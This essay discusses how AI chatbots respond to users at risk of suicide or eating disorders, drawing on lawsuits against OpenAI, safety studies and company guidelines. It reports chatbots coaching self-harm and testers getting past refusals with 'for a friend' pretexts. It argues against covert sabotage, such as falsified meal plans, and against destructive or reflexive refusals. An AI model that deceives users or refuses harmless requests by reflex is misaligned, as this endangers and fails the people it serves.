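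More suits have followed. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the eight states coordinated and share counsel but filed separately. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that they rely on consumer protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children, and that its version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce exposure to content on self-harm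 and eating disorders.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the families, filed three more suits that week. One concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), his father says that ChatGPT led the boy to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. If that is right, the chatbot helped to shape how he saw himself, as well as responding to a wish he already had. Nothing he asked could have given it permission to shape him in this way. At the start of December 2026, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

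### How chatbots answer

Chatbots had given harmful answers to vulnerable people before any of these suits. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, after users reported that it recommended ways to lose weight. Researchers had designed Tessa to give answers they had written in advance, and a randomized trial with about 700 women had found that it reduced concerns about weight and shape. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI. Much of the advice would have been ordinary in a magazine, but it was dangerous for the people Tessa was supposed to serve.

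For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the group sent its 60 prompts repeatedly to the underlying model, it judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The group chose prompts likely to produce harmful answers, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary teenagers get them. But the testers also got past some refusals by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

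McBain and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots distinguish levels of risk in questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by how risky a direct answer would be, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For the questions in between, the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish low risk from high. Gemini was far less likely than the others to answer, which made it safer on some questions but less useful on many more.

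Single questions are also easier for an assistant to handle than long conversations. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. It did so in 86% of longer simulated conversations, and in 70% of tests where it took over real conversations that an older model had often handled badly. The model it replaced, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2%, 56% and 36% on the same tests. Testing only single messages would have missed nearly all of this improvement, as well as how often the newer model still failed.

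Safeguards can fail for odd reasons. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, with a fictional patient who described suicidal thoughts. The service showed a crisis support banner in all 16 attempts, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description. Companies have since replaced most of these models, but the ImpactBench results suggest that newer ones still often behave harmfully.

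### What the companies' rules allow

Askell and colleagues write that when someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and that Anthropic thinks Claude should generally err on the side of autonomy. This guidance suits a mountaineer who wants to plan a solo winter climb. Claude can mention the avalanche forecast and then help with the route.

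Taken literally, the same sentence covers the woman with anorexia, because eating very little is legal and endangers nobody else. But unlike the climber, who has said nothing to suggest that his choice isn't his own, she has described an illness known to distort exactly this choice. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids using Claude to promote or facilitate suicide and self-harm, including disordered eating. "Generally" therefore has to allow exceptions for cases like hers. Feinberg's sliding threshold supports the exception, because her choice may be fatal.

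Askell and colleagues also want Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it has told it to stick to other topics. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no signs that they are in danger, and the user can't waive that condition.

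The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm, and to stay supportive and suggest help without claiming to know what the person was going through. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI's systems and human reviewers find signs that the teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring adults' self-harm cases to the police, to respect their privacy.

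### Declining, alerting and working against the user

"Refusal" covers several different things that an assistant might do when the woman asks for her meal plan.

The assistant can openly decline to help her lose weight and explain why. She then knows what it won't do, and she remains free to look elsewhere. But if it says nothing more, she has gained very little from mentioning her illness, and she may not mention it next time.

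Offering different help is usually better. The assistant could help her follow her clinic's eating plan, think of what to say to relatives who comment on her plate at the wedding, or write to her doctor. With someone who says they want to die, it can ask directly whether they are in danger now, keep talking, and encourage them to contact a crisis line or a person they trust. Askell and colleagues recommend that Claude look for alternatives like these, such as helping with part of a task or suggesting a safer route to the underlying goal.

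Alerting someone else is a much bigger step, because the person no longer controls what happens next. It may save a life, but it may also bring police to the door of somebody who was writing a song, or tell an abusive parent what a teenager has confided. False alarms would be common even with a good detector. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 people in danger and 49,925 people who are not, so fewer than 3% of those flagged would be in danger.

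Those odds are good enough for showing someone a helpline number, which briefly irritates the other 97%, but not nearly good enough for calling the police. An alert to the police therefore needs stronger evidence, a person who reads the conversation first, and users who knew in advance that it could happen.

The assistant could also secretly work against her by writing the meal plan she asked for but understating the calories in every dish, so that she eats more than she thinks. This is tempting because it might work, and because a woman who would reject honest help might accept such a plan.

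In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (2026), the pseudonymous writer hadad argues against refusals of this sort. The essay is about AI agents that operate computers. Its examples include an agent locking someone out of their own system and one leaving notes that stop other agents from finishing a task. hadad thinks an AI should stop and say so, and that the company, not the AI, should decide whether to go further by banning an account or notifying the authorities.

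One of hadad's reasons is that training shapes refusals like any other behavior, so a model that learns to sabotage people when it judges this justified may also do so in cases its designers didn't intend. Another is that if an agent locks out anybody who seems to be doing something terrible, an attacker can get an innocent person locked out just by planting a file that incriminates them. hadad also argues that the harm would fall mostly on legitimate users, since determined wrongdoers can isolate their AI so that it can't act against them.

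Most of this carries over to the false meal plan. The system will sometimes be wrong about who is ill, and a man with diabetes who calculates his insulin from the same falsified figures could end up in hospital. He can't complain about a refusal he doesn't know has happened. The woman may also discover that the figures are false by checking a packet, and after that she has no reason to believe the assistant when it tells her she is in danger. hadad leaves room for exceptions in "certain very extreme cases," but this doesn't seem to be one of them, because the assistant can decline. Askell and colleagues take the same view of concealment, and say that when Claude declines, it should not give a worse answer while pretending to do its best.

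### People who are not ill

Most people who ask about weight loss don't have an eating disorder, and many who ask about suicide are not suicidal. They include nurses, novelists, people who have lost a brother, and parents who have found something worrying on a daughter's phone. If an assistant treats all of them as patients, the parents don't learn what signs to look for, and the bereaved get a crisis line number when they ask about grief.

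Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. They also worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone brings up feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. People in distress also notice when an assistant is protecting itself. Someone who has finally told a chatbot that they think about dying, and gets back a stock paragraph and a hotline number, may conclude that the subject can't be discussed.

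Anthropic's figures suggest that a model can refuse less without protecting fewer people. The version of Opus 4.5 that responded appropriately to 98.6% of risky single messages refused only 0.075% of harmless ones on the same subject. However, these were test messages, which are probably clearer than real ones. McBain and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots struggle most with questions that fall between clearly risky and clearly harmless.

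When asked about self-starvation or suicide, an assistant should give general information freely and be more careful with anything that would directly help someone hurt themselves. It can explain to anybody what anorexia does to the heart, or how to talk to a friend who seems suicidal. It can give an ordinary weight-loss plan to someone who has said nothing worrying, and avoid giving anyone an extreme plan, which protects people who are ill and haven't mentioned it. Deciding by a person's weight instead would miss some of them, because people of any size can have an eating disorder.

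A history of illness shouldn't count against a person forever either. Suppose the woman comes back in six years, says she is well, and wants help with a diet her doctor has recommended for her blood pressure. The assistant can't verify this, and people with anorexia sometimes hide a relapse. But it can ask what the doctor suggested, help her cook meals that fit, and leave any weight target to the doctor. If she wants to eat less than the doctor advised, it should say openly that it won't help with that.
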